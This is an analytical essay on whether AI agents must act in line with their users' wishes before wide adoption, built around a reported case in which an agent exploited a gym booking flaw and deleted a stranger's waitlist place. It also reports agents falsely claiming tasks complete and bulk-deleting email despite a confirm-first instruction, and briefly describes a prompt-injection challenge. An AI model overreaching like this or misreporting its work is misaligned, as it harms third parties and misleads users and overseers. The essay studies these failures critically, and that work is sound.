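# Alignment of AI agents with their users as a condition for wide adoption

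## What does it mean for an agent's actions to be aligned with its user?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. Agents book tables, buy goods, sort and delete email, edit files and write code, usually through the person's own accounts. A chatbot's user can read its text before deciding whether to use it, whereas an agent's user often learns the details of its actions afterwards. In AI research, "alignment" means the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Many researchers, developers and commentators argue that agents cannot, or should not, be widely adopted until their actions reliably fit what their users want and value. Judging that claim requires knowing exactly what the actions should fit. There are at least five candidates, and a small incident at an Australian gym helps to distinguish them.

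### The gym case

Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) broke the story on 10 August 2026. They presented it as possibly the first known autonomous cyber attack in Australia, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The user was Andrew Bird, whom The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) identifies as head of AI at an Australian firm. The events happened in April, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian retelling of a BBC report. Bird was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that takes instructions over WhatsApp, and had already let it manage his email, calendar and restaurant bookings.

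Bird found booking gym classes a chore, so he gave that task to the agent too. The agent soon reported that it could book him into classes months ahead, well past the gym's limit, because the booking software did not properly enforce its rules. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. The agent found a second, similar weakness, used it to delete the entry of the member in first place, and reported that Bird had moved from fourth to third. He told it to put the member back, but it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent's reply, in which it apologized ("I should have been more careful") and promised to leave other people's places alone. Bird then had it draft an email to the software supplier about the flaw.

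The ABC worked from chat logs and screenshots that Bird supplied, so the evidence comes almost entirely from him, and he has since deleted his own blog post on the episode without giving a reason. A test by the security firm Aikido offers some outside support. In late August, Aikido built a synthetic copy of the booking site and ran the same AI model on it ten times. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that the model bypassed the booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another member's booking in two. Aikido's opening prompts all pointed the model at the site's inner workings, and the firm published no comparison with a plain request for a class. The runs therefore make Bird's account believable but don't show how often an ordinary errand would end this way.

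### Who and what was acting

Some headline writers put the hack down to Claude and others to OpenClaw. These are different things. Claude Opus 4.6, which the company Anthropic makes, is a *model*: a trained program that turns text into text and has no effect on the world until something acts on its output. OpenClaw is a *harness*, the software around a model that supplies tools and memory and decides which actions run without a person's approval. An *agent* is the two of them running together. The model sits in a loop with tools, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next, towards a goal that someone has given it. (Usage varies. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail, leaves open where an advanced assistant ends and an agent begins.)

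Anthropic trained the model behind Bird's agent, and an open-source project wrote the harness. Their relationship was unsettled. The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* notes that in April Anthropic changed its policy so that Claude subscribers could no longer connect directly to outside harnesses such as OpenClaw.

A *tool call* is an action that an agent takes through outside software, such as deleting the stranger's entry. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of what the agent observed and did on the task, here from the first booking request through the early bookings and the deletion to the draft email. Bird was the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acted. For an agent at work, the principal may be the employer. A *third party* is anyone affected by an agent's action who is neither its user nor its developer. In this case,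 the third parties included the gym and the member who lost the place. Nobody has publicly identified that member, and IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* found no indication that anyone told them why their place had gone.

A user's *mandate* is the set of actions they have authorised for a task, in words or by clear implication. Most of any mandate is implied. Bird presumably never told the agent to log in as him or read the timetable, and it would have been useless if it had waited for him to say so. But that doesn't mean he allowed everything he didn't forbid. If I send a friend to get concert tickets, I haven't authorised the friend to take them out of another customer's bag, and nobody would say my instructions should have ruled that out.

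Deleting a stranger's entry falls outside the mandate on any sensible reading. The early bookings are a harder case. Bird wanted places in classes that filled quickly, and booking early is how people get them, but the gym limited how early they could book. The accounts also differ on what the agent did. Tom's Hardware reports that it offered him the forbidden dates, which would at least have left the decision with him, while The Hacker News reports that it booked them.

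*Overreach* is an action outside the mandate, taken in pursuit of the user's own goal. Some papers call it overeager behaviour. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" (quoted in The Hacker News), and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the gym case as "agentic overreach".

OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, classes the case partly as misuse. That word suggests that a person used the agent for a bad purpose, and Bird asked for nothing bad. The classification by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, fits better. ASD (2026) treats the case as an example of goal misalignment and of specification gaming, in which an agent finds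 a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. However, an agent can be misaligned with its user in other ways than by missing the user's intention.

### Five things an agent could be aligned with

1. The user's literal instruction: what the words say.
2. The intention behind it: what the user meant to bring about by giving it.
3. The user's preferences: what the user would choose between given options, such as a cheaper flight over a later one.
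4. The user's interests: what is good for the user, whether or not the user has thought about it.
5. The user's values: standards the user holds across many choices, such as fairness to others or privacy.

The agent did best on the first. Bird wanted a class and got one. How well it did on the waiting list depends on what Bird said. Axios reports that he asked the agent to move him up, whereas in both Indian Express articles he asked whether a move was possible. If he gave an order, the agent carried it out by moving him up one place. If he asked a question, a sentence would have answered it, but the agent tried to move him. A system trained on human language could understandably take the question for a request, because people often phrase requests as questions, such as "can you get me a table for eight?"

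The agent failed to follow Bird's intention. He meant to get into a class by the means open to a gym member, or at most to find out whether there was some way to move up the list. According to A1.ro, he says he never intended to cancel anyone's place, and his telling the agent to reverse the deletion supports this. Oliver Smith, the Aikido researcher who reported on the re-creation, suggests two ways a model might get from a harmless request to an act like this. Safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests for something harmful and too weakly to indirect ones, or models may stop taking the ethical context into account over a run of repeated actions. Both are still guesses. The first would explain why a model that might refuse a request to remove someone from a list could still do it when nobody had asked.

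Preferences need more care, because whether an action matches them depends on how the options are described. Bird preferred third place to fourth, which is why he asked. But he preferred fourth place with the list intact to third place with a stranger thrown off it, as he showed by trying to get the stranger back. An agent that has only the first comparison to go on will look aligned when judged by list position and still get the actual choice wrong. I suspect most people's preferences about errands work this way, or at least it is hard to think of one that doesn't. People leave the side conditions unstated because they don't expect them to come up.

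Bird's interests include some he may not have had in mind, such as avoiding criminal liability. IBTimes UK points to three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code that cover such conduct, the most serious of which carries up to ten years in prison. All three require proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised, and Bird had only asked for a place in a class. No one has reported any charges. (The same article says Bird took first place on the list, which the agent's own message contradicts, so its legal summary also deserves some caution.) But once the agent had described the flaw to him, Bird knew about it, and using it again would presumably have weakened his legal position. An agent serves its user badly if it improves his chances of getting into a Pilates class by raising questions about computer crime, even if he never faces charges.

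The value at stake was fairness in a queue. Bird seems to hold it, though not strongly. He tried to have the member reinstated and reported the flaw, but he also said that it wasn't the end of the world and that he hadn't blamed himself much. The agent failed here as well. Values are the hardest of the five to infer from a request, since "book me a class" doesn't show how the speaker feels about queues. But the agent needed no special knowledge of Bird, because nearly everyone who joins a waiting list expects to keep their place on it. Respecting that expectation would have been enough to act in line with his values.

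OODA Loop's *ai agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes Bird's blog as saying that the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful." That is fair if being helpful means advancing the stated goal. *Action alignment* requires more than that. It is the degree to which an agent's actions, including their side effects, fit its user's mandate, preferences and values. The definition excludes the user's interests because an agent that overrides its user for the user's own good no longer acts on the user's authority. Alignment can vary within a single trajectory. The bot's actions fitted the user's mandate, preferences and values when it booked an ordinary class, but not when it deleted the stranger's entry, which fitted none of them.

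### Failures of capability and failures of security

Sometimes an agent fails because it can't do the task. For example, it might pick the wrong date or get stuck on the payment page. These are failures of *capability* rather than alignment. The gym case includes a small capability failure, since Bird asked the agent to restore the member and it could not.

The deletion itself is close to the opposite of a failure of capability. A weaker agent would never have found the flaw, and the stranger would still have been first in line. In the blog post that The Indian Express quotes, Bird wrote that a system that gets better at understanding code, tracing logic and acting over many steps also gets better at finding vulnerabilities, because these are the same skills. If he is right, better models will reduce failures of capability but give agents more ways to overreach, unless something else about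 the models changes too.

In a *security* failure, by contrast, an outsider takes control of the agent, for instance by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read (prompt injection). The gym's software had security holes, but no account suggests that anyone had hijacked Bird's agent, which was working for him throughout.

An agent can resist attacks from strangers and still overreach when acting for its own user. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his OpenClaw agent and trick it into leaking a secret. Some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, the same model that Bird used. The challenge tested only one route of attack, and Irarrázaval had explicitly instructed the agent not to leak secrets, so the result does not show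 that such agents are secure in general.

Users may be unable to tell the three kinds of failure apart. Suppose Bird had noticed only that a name was missing from the list the next morning. The agent might have confused the stranger's entry with his own, which would be a failure of capability. An attacker might have planted an instruction. Or the agent might have deleted the entry to move him up. The list would look the same in every case, so he would need the agent's trajectory to find out which had happened. Few people who use a chat agent for errands will read one.

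Bird knew what had happened because the agent told him in a message, which described the deletion as a test of the software's checks. A chat log cannot show whether testing was really the reason, since a model's explanation of its own action is just more text that the model has produced. Such reports can also be plainly false. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents reporting requests as complete when they were not. In some cases, an agent reported that it had deleted confidential information while the underlying data remained accessible, so a user who trusted the message would not have noticed the failure.

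A failure can be hard to classify even when the user watches it happen. In February, Willison (2026) reproduced a post by an OpenClaw user who had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails in bulk from the inbox. The user couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The agent appeared to disregard even the literal instruction, but the instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was working from, which would make this a failure of memory, and so of capability rather than alignment. The user had no way of knowing which had happened while trying to stop the agent.

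## Why should adoption depend on alignment?

People who call alignment a condition for wide adoption can mean three different things. The behavioural reading is a prediction that users won't hand tasks to agents until they trust them. The economic reading is that delegation won't be worthwhile until agents need less checking, because an agent that needs constant checking saves its user very little. The normative reading is that firms ought to keep agents out of large-scale use until the agents' actions reliably fit what users want and value.

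Each reading can be true when the others are false. If users come to trust an agent that saves them money at strangers' expense, they'll adopt it without waiting for alignment, even though it may be wrong to sell it to them. An agent could also be well worth using but go unused because people don't trust it. Surveys and usage data can test the behavioural reading. The other two depend more on argument, much of it from economics and law, where scholars have long studied what happens when one person acts for another.

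### The cost of having someone act for you

The classic treatment is by Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and hands over some of the decisions. If both of them pursue their own ends, the agent won't always do what is best for the principal. The resulting *agency costs* have three parts:

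- *Monitoring* is what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line, including budget limits and operating rules as well as watching.
- *Bonding* is what the agent spends on guaranteeing that he won't harm the principal, or that the principal will get compensation if he does.
- *Residual loss* is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones.

For a user like Andrew Bird, whose agent deleted a stranger from a gym's waiting list, monitoring would mean reading the agent's logs. A provider's promise to refund him for the agent's mistakes would be a form of bonding.

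These costs arise because the principal knows less than the agent. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the theory to firms that adopt AI models. Before choosing a model, a firm can't see how well aligned it is (hidden information, or "hidden characteristics" in the paper's terms). Once the model is at work, the firm can't verify everything it does (hidden action). Firms can reduce the first problem by *screening*, such as by testing the model, and developers can reduce it by *signalling*, such as by publishing documentation. To address the second problem, firms can monitor the model's output.

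Kaltenpoth and Müller also cite the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so the sellers of good cars leave. Similarly, if users can't tell which agents are aligned, a developer who spends heavily on alignment might gain few customers by it. This is a problem for the behavioural reading, because users can only respond to the alignment they can see. They might trust a badly aligned agent after a run of pleasant experiences, or avoid a well-aligned one after a single widely reported accident.

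The theory only partly applies to AI agents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the usual way to correct a human agent's behavior is to appeal to their self-interest with bonuses and penalties. An AI agent has no obvious self-interest, and giving it one would create the conflict that bonuses are meant to fix. An AI agent's failures often come from incompetence rather than bad motives, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy because the question is unfamiliar. However, Kolt doesn't conclude that AI agents are loyal by default, because profit-seeking companies build them and users may not know where the company's interests conflict with their own.

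With bonuses ruled out, a user has to rely more on supervision or on an agent whose behaviour is right to begin with. But Kolt notes that a principal can't control an agent closely without undermining the point of delegating. If Bird had watched every step of every booking, he might as well have booked the classes himself. The main argument for the economic reading is that alignment is valuable because it removes the need for supervision that would use up the savings from delegating.

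But principal-agent theory doesn't imply that alignment has to come first. Jensen and Meckling open with Adam Smith's 1776 warning that negligence and waste must always prevail in joint-stock companies, whose directors manage other people's money. Such companies spread anyway. Jensen and Meckling explain that people buy shares in firms whose managers don't maximise the firms' value because investors can still profit after agency costs, which audits, accounting reports and restrictions on managers help keep down. By analogy, users could adopt imperfectly aligned agents in large numbers if the agents' work were worth enough to them.

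### Why instructions always have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why better instructions won't be enough to avoid the problem. In economics, the ideal arrangement between principal and agent is a *complete contingent contract*, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this because people can't foresee every circumstance, working out the terms takes time and money, and courts can't verify some of the facts the terms would depend on. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

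Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same difficulties when they write a *reward function*, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their paper predates today's agents, which take instructions in ordinary language, but the problem applies at least as well to a user's request, because someone who asks an agent for a gym class won't list everything it mustn't do to the waiting list.

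Their main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on moving boxes. A human mover with a contract that pays only for moving boxes would walk round the vase. The written terms are the same, but the mover's contract also has implied terms from law and custom. The mover can predict that other people would condemn breaking the vase, and expects that doing so would lead to lost money, a damaged reputation or shame.

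Implied terms matter for adoption because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue, they make people more willing to enter contracts they know are incomplete. The customer can hire the mover without thinking about vases because somebody else's rules already cover them. This is a good theoretical argument for the behavioural reading. If users could count on an agent to fill gaps as a decent human helper would, they could hand over a task in one sentence. Otherwise they have to either anticipate every gap or do the task themselves.

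A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients and there isn't time to go round the vase. Most people would then want the mover to break it. But the vase might be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it will hurt their recovery. An agent would need to predict how the people concerned would judge an action in a given situation, and to count likely condemnation against taking it.

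Getting better at the stated task may not help with any of this. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts can draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to teach to the test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to AI. If developers reward agents mainly for completing tasks, which is easy to score, agents may get better at that but no better, or even worse, at avoiding side effects such as breaking a vase.

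The argument also rules out the most demanding version of the claim about adoption, that it requires complete instructions. Such instructions will never exist, and people hire movers without them every day. Users need agents to fill the gaps acceptably. Human helpers do so partly because they bear consequences, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties are hard to transfer to an AI system. A court can't deter an agent by fining it. Fining the company that supplied the agent or the person who used it may lead to better agents, but it won't make a particular agent more careful around a vase.

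### OpenAI's white paper

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, states the economic condition almost word for word. It says that agents can be substantially beneficial as long as their benefits exceed the cost of setting them up and operating them safely.

Shavit and colleagues describe several benefits of agents. An agent that can browse the web and revise its own searches may give more accurate answers than a model that can't. It can save time by writing code, running it and fixing the errors without returning to the user at each step. It can ask a clarifying question where an ordinary app would have pages of settings. It also lets one person do more. For example, a radiologist's agent might compile reports and ask patients basic follow-up questions, leaving the radiologist free to see more patients.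 Shavit and colleagues also expect AI's wider effects on the economy and science to be larger and come sooner if systems can act by themselves. They do not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The risks they describe include agents failing at their tasks, attackers taking control of agents, and people using agents to do harm. They also worry that competition may push firms to adopt agents before vetting them. They claim that society can get the full benefits of agents only if it makes them safe. This leaves open whether it could get a good part of the benefits from agents that are less than safe.

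In the best-known example from Shavit and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. Shavit and colleagues list four parties who could have prevented this. The model's developer could have made it more reliable and better aligned with users. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let an unreliable agent make purchases. The airline could have required a human's consent.

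Only the developer's remedy involves alignment, so even on OpenAI's account alignment is one safeguard among several. (Shavit and colleagues also define "user-alignment" narrowly, as a system's tendency to follow the goals a user specifies, which leaves out most of what went wrong at the gym.) But the other remedies have drawbacks. Approvals take up the user's attention, a ban on purchases prevents an agent from doing the shopping, and a consent rule at the airline would inconvenience people whose agents work well. The case for alignment as a condition of adoption is strongest where these drawbacks would outweigh the benefits of delegation.

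### A worked example

Suppose an agent saves its user $20 worth of time on a task, and a misstep costs $300. A misstep here is any harmful mistake, whether the agent overreached or just got something wrong. If the chance of a misstep is *p*, the user gains 20 − 300*p* dollars per task on average. The user therefore gains $5 at a misstep rate of 5%, loses $10 at 10%, and breaks even at 20/300, or about 6.7%.

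Now suppose the user can check the agent's work. A check costs $8 worth of time and catches 60% of missteps before they do any damage. The average gain becomes 20 − 8 − (0.4 × 300*p*), or 12 − 120*p*. At a 10% misstep rate this is exactly zero, so checking turns a loss of $10 into a draw. (If the user also had to redo the task by hand after each catch, the lost savings would cost another $1.20 on average, and the user would be slightly worse off than without an agent.)

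So far the user has borne the whole $300 cost. Suppose instead that $200 of it falls on other people, as when an agent deletes a stranger's booking. At the 10% rate, the user now gains an average of $10 per task without checking, but the user and those other people together still lose $10.

| Misstep rate | Average gain if user pays all, no check | Average gain if user pays all, with check | User's average gain if others bear $200, no check |
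|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $14 | $9.60 | $18 |
| 5% | $5 | $6 | $15 |
| 10% | −$10 | $0 | $10 |
| 15% | −$25 | −$6 | $5 |

A user who pays for everything should use the agent without checks when the misstep rate is below about 4.4%, check its work between 4.4% and 10%, and do the task by hand above 10%. The economic reading is therefore correct in a modest form. A less reliable agent can still be worth using, but the gain shrinks as the misstep rate rises and reaches zero at 10%.

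The decision changes abruptly at those thresholds, as it does in the more general model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). In that model, a worker chooses how often to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. The worker's payoff is the expected benefit from success minus the expected loss from failure and the cost of the work, including any checking and redoing. For a given level of checking, this payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, except in the rare case where the two are equally good. A tiny improvement in the AI, or in the worker's ability to spot errors, can move a worker from one to the other. If real users behave at all like this, adoption could come in jumps even though agents improve smoothly.

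Huang and colleagues also show that delegation can benefit the worker and harm the employer. With their illustrative default values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose that doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 4 units, and that the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. By their formulas, working by hand gives the worker a payoff of 0.5 and the employer 6.3, while delegating without checks gives the worker 3.1 and the employer 4.9. Delegation saves the worker's effort, but the employer bears much of the loss from the extra failures. This happens even though the worker hasn't been careless or overestimated the AI.

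The same is true in the invented example when others bear $200 of the cost of a misstep. At a 10% misstep rate, checking the agent's work would improve the combined result for everyone by $10, but would reduce the user's own average gain from $10 to $8. A selfish user would skip the check and keep using the agent unchecked until the misstep rate reached about 13%. The behavioural and economic readings, at least as they apply to the user, are therefore weakest in the cases where the normative reading is most urgent.

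### How small chances add up

The example treats a task as a single gamble, but an agent may take dozens of actions to complete one. Shavit and colleagues warn that even if errors are rare in any single action, failure can become likely over a long sequence. If each action independently has a 1% chance of a misstep, the chance of at least one in 50 actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. By the seventh action, the chance has passed 6.7%, the point at which the user in the example breaks even. To stay below 6.7% over all 50 actions, the agent would need a misstep rate of about 0.14% per action, or one in roughly 700.

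The 39% is only an illustration, because mistakes in different actions are probably not independent. An agent that misreads its task at the start will probably act on the misreading throughout. Its earlier actions also become part of the text it works from, so one mistake can lead to others. Oliver Smith of Aikido, the firm that re-created the gym case, guessed that models may lose track of the ethical context over repeated actions, which would make later missteps more likely than early ones. On the other hand, an agent may notice a mistake and fix it before it does harm. Actions also differ in risk. Reading a timetable is much less risky than deleting an entry.

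The chance that a task contains a misstep depends heavily on whether missteps cluster. With a 1% chance per action, a task of 50 actions contains 0.5 missteps on average, whether or not they are independent. If missteps always came together, 1 task in 100 would go wrong at every step and the rest would go perfectly. If no task ever had more than one, half of all tasks would contain a misstep. The chance of at least one misstep could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 50%. Whether clustering is better for the user depends on whether the 50th misstep in a task does as much damage as the first.

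Testing the parts of a task separately doesn't show how well an agent will do the whole task. Shavit and colleagues describe an early developer of an agent for fixing cloud-computing problems who tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. They recommend such tests but add that an agent may do each part reliably and still fail to chain them together. They think the best available test is to run the agent from start to finish in conditions as close as possible to real use.

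### When something else could do the job

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of the normative reading, which Kolt quotes. Wiener wrote that people should make sure the goal they give a machine is the one they actually want, and not just something that resembles it. He was writing about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody has the information to step in before it is complete, a condition that is less often remembered. His warning has less force where people can step in or put things right afterwards.

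Reversibility can make a large difference. If the user in the example could undo most of the damage, reducing the cost of a misstep from $300 to $30, delegation would pay at any misstep rate below two in three. Shavit and colleagues want humans to approve decisions that are too important to get wrong, such as large, irreversible payments, and suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. But it isn't always clear in advance which actions can be reversed. For example, Bird's agent couldn't undo the removal of a name from a waiting list, although that looks easy to reverse.

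Undoing a misstep also requires someone to notice it. Suppose the misstep rate is 10% but the user never notices half of the missteps. The user will estimate the rate at 5% and expect to gain $5 per task while actually losing $10. Alignment is especially important here because overreach tends to be harder to notice than incompetence. For example, a user whose agent fails to book a gym class will find out at the gym, but if the agent gets a place in the class by removing someone else from it, the user sees a successful booking.

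Refunds are the kind of bonding that Jensen and Meckling had in mind, and they might reassure users without any improvement in the agent. If the provider refunded $200 of every $300 loss, the user would gain $10 per task at a 10% misstep rate, the same as when strangers bear the $200. But the provider would pay out an average of $20 per task, and once it charged enough to cover that, the user would be back to losing $10. A refund only moves the loss to someone else, but unlike strangers, the provider has agreed to pay and has both a reason and some ability to prevent the next misstep.

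Insurance works in much the same way. At a 5% misstep rate, an insurer that covered the full $300 would pay out an average of $15 per task, and might charge $17. The user would then gain a certain $3 per task, instead of an average of $5 with a 5% chance of losing $280. Many people would prefer that, so insurance could remove the fear that keeps them from using an agent that is already worth using. It wouldn't make an agent with a 10% misstep rate worth using, because the premium would have to be at least $30 to save $20.

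Insurers also depend on their customers' losses not all arriving together, which is a problem with agents because many of them run on the same few models and can fail together. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbots normally fail 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle the failures. If a shared fault took down all the chatbots, lending would stop. A shared fault in a popular shopping agent could likewise produce a very large number of claims in one afternoon.

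Compensation helps people outside the deal least. The gym member who lost a place apparently never learned why, and someone who doesn't know what happened can't make a claim. Such losses can also be hidden in a favourable total. If the agent missteps on 5% of tasks and each misstep costs others $200, the user gains $15 per task and strangers lose $10, for a net gain of $5. Someone who holds the normative reading can object however large the total grows, because the strangers never agreed to the arrangement. Aligning the agent with its user won't necessarily answer the objection either, since some users don't care about strangers.

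On the normative reading, the cost of waiting matters too. If a year's delay would bring the misstep rate down from 10% to 5%, people avoid a loss of $10 on each unchecked task they postpone. If the rate is already 5%, they give up a gain of $5 on each one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related choice for designers, who can release a system now or wait until they know enough to specify its rewards better. They note that people sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate as they learn more. Developers can likewise release agents and revise them later, but only if the early mistakes are visible and small enough to repair. Developers may learn some of what they need to know only once people use the agents.

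The simplest substitute for alignment is to delegate only low-stakes tasks. If the worst possible misstep cost less than the $20 saving, the user would benefit however often the agent made one, and Shavit and colleagues accept that low-stakes tasks may not need a reliable agent. Many tasks might qualify, and agents could become common by doing them. But the stakes depend on what the agent can access as well as on what the user asks for. Booking a Pilates class is a low-stakes errand, yet Bird's agent interfered with a stranger's booking while doing it.

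## Do people and firms wait for aligned agents before they use them?

Andrew Bird didn't wait for agents to be aligned before letting one handle his email and bookings. If the behavioural reading is right, people won't delegate tasks until they trust agents, so users like him should be rare. They are still a minority, but a fast-growing one, and many seem to hand over less than he did.

### What people say

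Three companies asked consumers about delegation in 2026, and a finding that people want agents but need more reassurance would suit all three commercially. EY (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 18,152 adults in 23 markets, and TechRadar's *'Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability'* gives its UK results. Accenture, also a consulting firm, surveyed more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries, according to TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*. Okta, which sells software for sign-ins and permissions, covered delegation in its 2026 report on customer identity, which Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* summarises.

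| What respondents said | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They would let an agent complete purchases without their approval | Accenture, 16 countries | 9% |
| They would feel comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI | EY, UK | 14% |
| They had used AI that acts without human intervention in the past six months | EY, 23 markets | 16% |
| They would let an agent make the final choice of purchase within preset limits, such as a budget | Accenture, 16 countries | 32% |
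| They were ready to let AI make final decisions for them, or at least handle routine ones | Okta, North America | 37% |
| They would let AI act for them if they could approve or undo the action | Okta, most uses | Over 50% |

People say they are more willing to use an agent when they would keep more control over it. Few would let one spend their money without their approval, but for most uses a majority would accept an agent whose actions they could check or reverse.

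Okta asked how willing people would be "to allow an AI tool to take the following actions on your behalf". Its 37% combines people who would hand over final decisions with people who would hand over only routine ones, so the share ready for full delegation must be smaller. EY doesn't give the exact question behind its 16%, but the uses it lists include rides in self-driving vehicles (9% of respondents), purchases by AI agents (10%), and automatic refilling of shopping carts or handling of banking tasks (11%). Someone who has taken a driverless taxi has used AI that acts without human intervention, but hasn't given a model access to their accounts. The share who have used an agent with that access may be closer to 10%. EY also gives each market equal weight, so Denmark counts for as much as India. Autonomous AI is more common (24%) in the eight markets that EY calls "Pioneers", which include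 India, mainland China and Brazil.

In Accenture's survey, 74% of respondents also said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. This is hard to reconcile with the 9% who would let an agent buy things without approval, unless most respondents would also want to approve a best friend's purchases.

None of these figures isolates alignment. Two-thirds of EY's respondents worried about AI systems being hacked or breached, which is a security concern. Two-thirds also thought human oversight essential, but a person might want oversight because an agent could harm others, such as by pushing a stranger off a waiting list, or because it could make a mistake, such as booking the wrong date. Some of the reluctance extends to AI tools other than agents. The National Law Review cites a Pew Research Center finding that 51% of Americans had avoided AI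 chatbots, with privacy among the leading reasons. Making agents behave better may do little to persuade people who won't use a chatbot.

People are also bad at predicting what they will do with a product they haven't tried. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences about agents in everyday scenarios, notes that stated preferences may change once users experience real errors, benefits and interaction costs.

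### What people do

In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that could send emails, book flights and buy things. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied its use on desktop computers from 9 July to 22 October that year. All but one of them worked for Perplexity. They had data on millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries, and sorted the requests of 100,000 randomly chosen agent users by task. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as email, so ordinary web searches didn't count.

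People mostly delegated mundane tasks. Productivity tasks such as editing documents made up 36% of agentic queries, followed by learning and research (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Seven of the ten most common tasks were finding, summarising or navigating something, and none was a purchase or a payment. People who used the agent for shopping mainly had it look for products. Managing account settings, at about 4%, was the task in the top ten that could most obviously cause damage.

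These users differed from typical consumers. Perplexity first gave Comet to subscribers who paid $200 a month and to some people from a waiting list. This group was 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of agentic queries, and its average member made nine times as many as someone who got access when Comet opened to everyone in October. Yang and colleagues see this as the usual pattern of early adopters driving a technology's first use. But the first group had up to 15 weeks to make queries and the last had about three, which alone could produce a fivefold gap. Early adopters may therefore have been less enthusiastic than they appear, although software engineers and other digital workers were still the largest occupational group among the agent's users.

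Not every agentic query reflected a decision to delegate, because Comet itself predicted from each query whether to start the agent. In the company's tests, about one in ten of the queries that its software selected for browser control didn't need it. A few users may therefore have been counted as adopters when they had only typed a question.

The Comet data cover too short a period to show how trust develops, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has evidence on that from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

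Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise the agent, but with less effort.

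Automatic approval may also have risen because users who distrusted the product from the start left before reaching 750 sessions. Their leaving would raise the average even if nobody's trust had changed. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users setting the product up to suit them as they get to know it.

Claude Code's longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the threshold for the top 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it later fell somewhat as many new users joined. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The same reasoning applies to alignment, because new models differ from old ones in behavior as well as capability. If many users had been waiting for a better-behaved model, the use of long turns should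 have jumped at some release.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Around 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't see what happened outside its own systems. It may have missed later human review and unreported harm.

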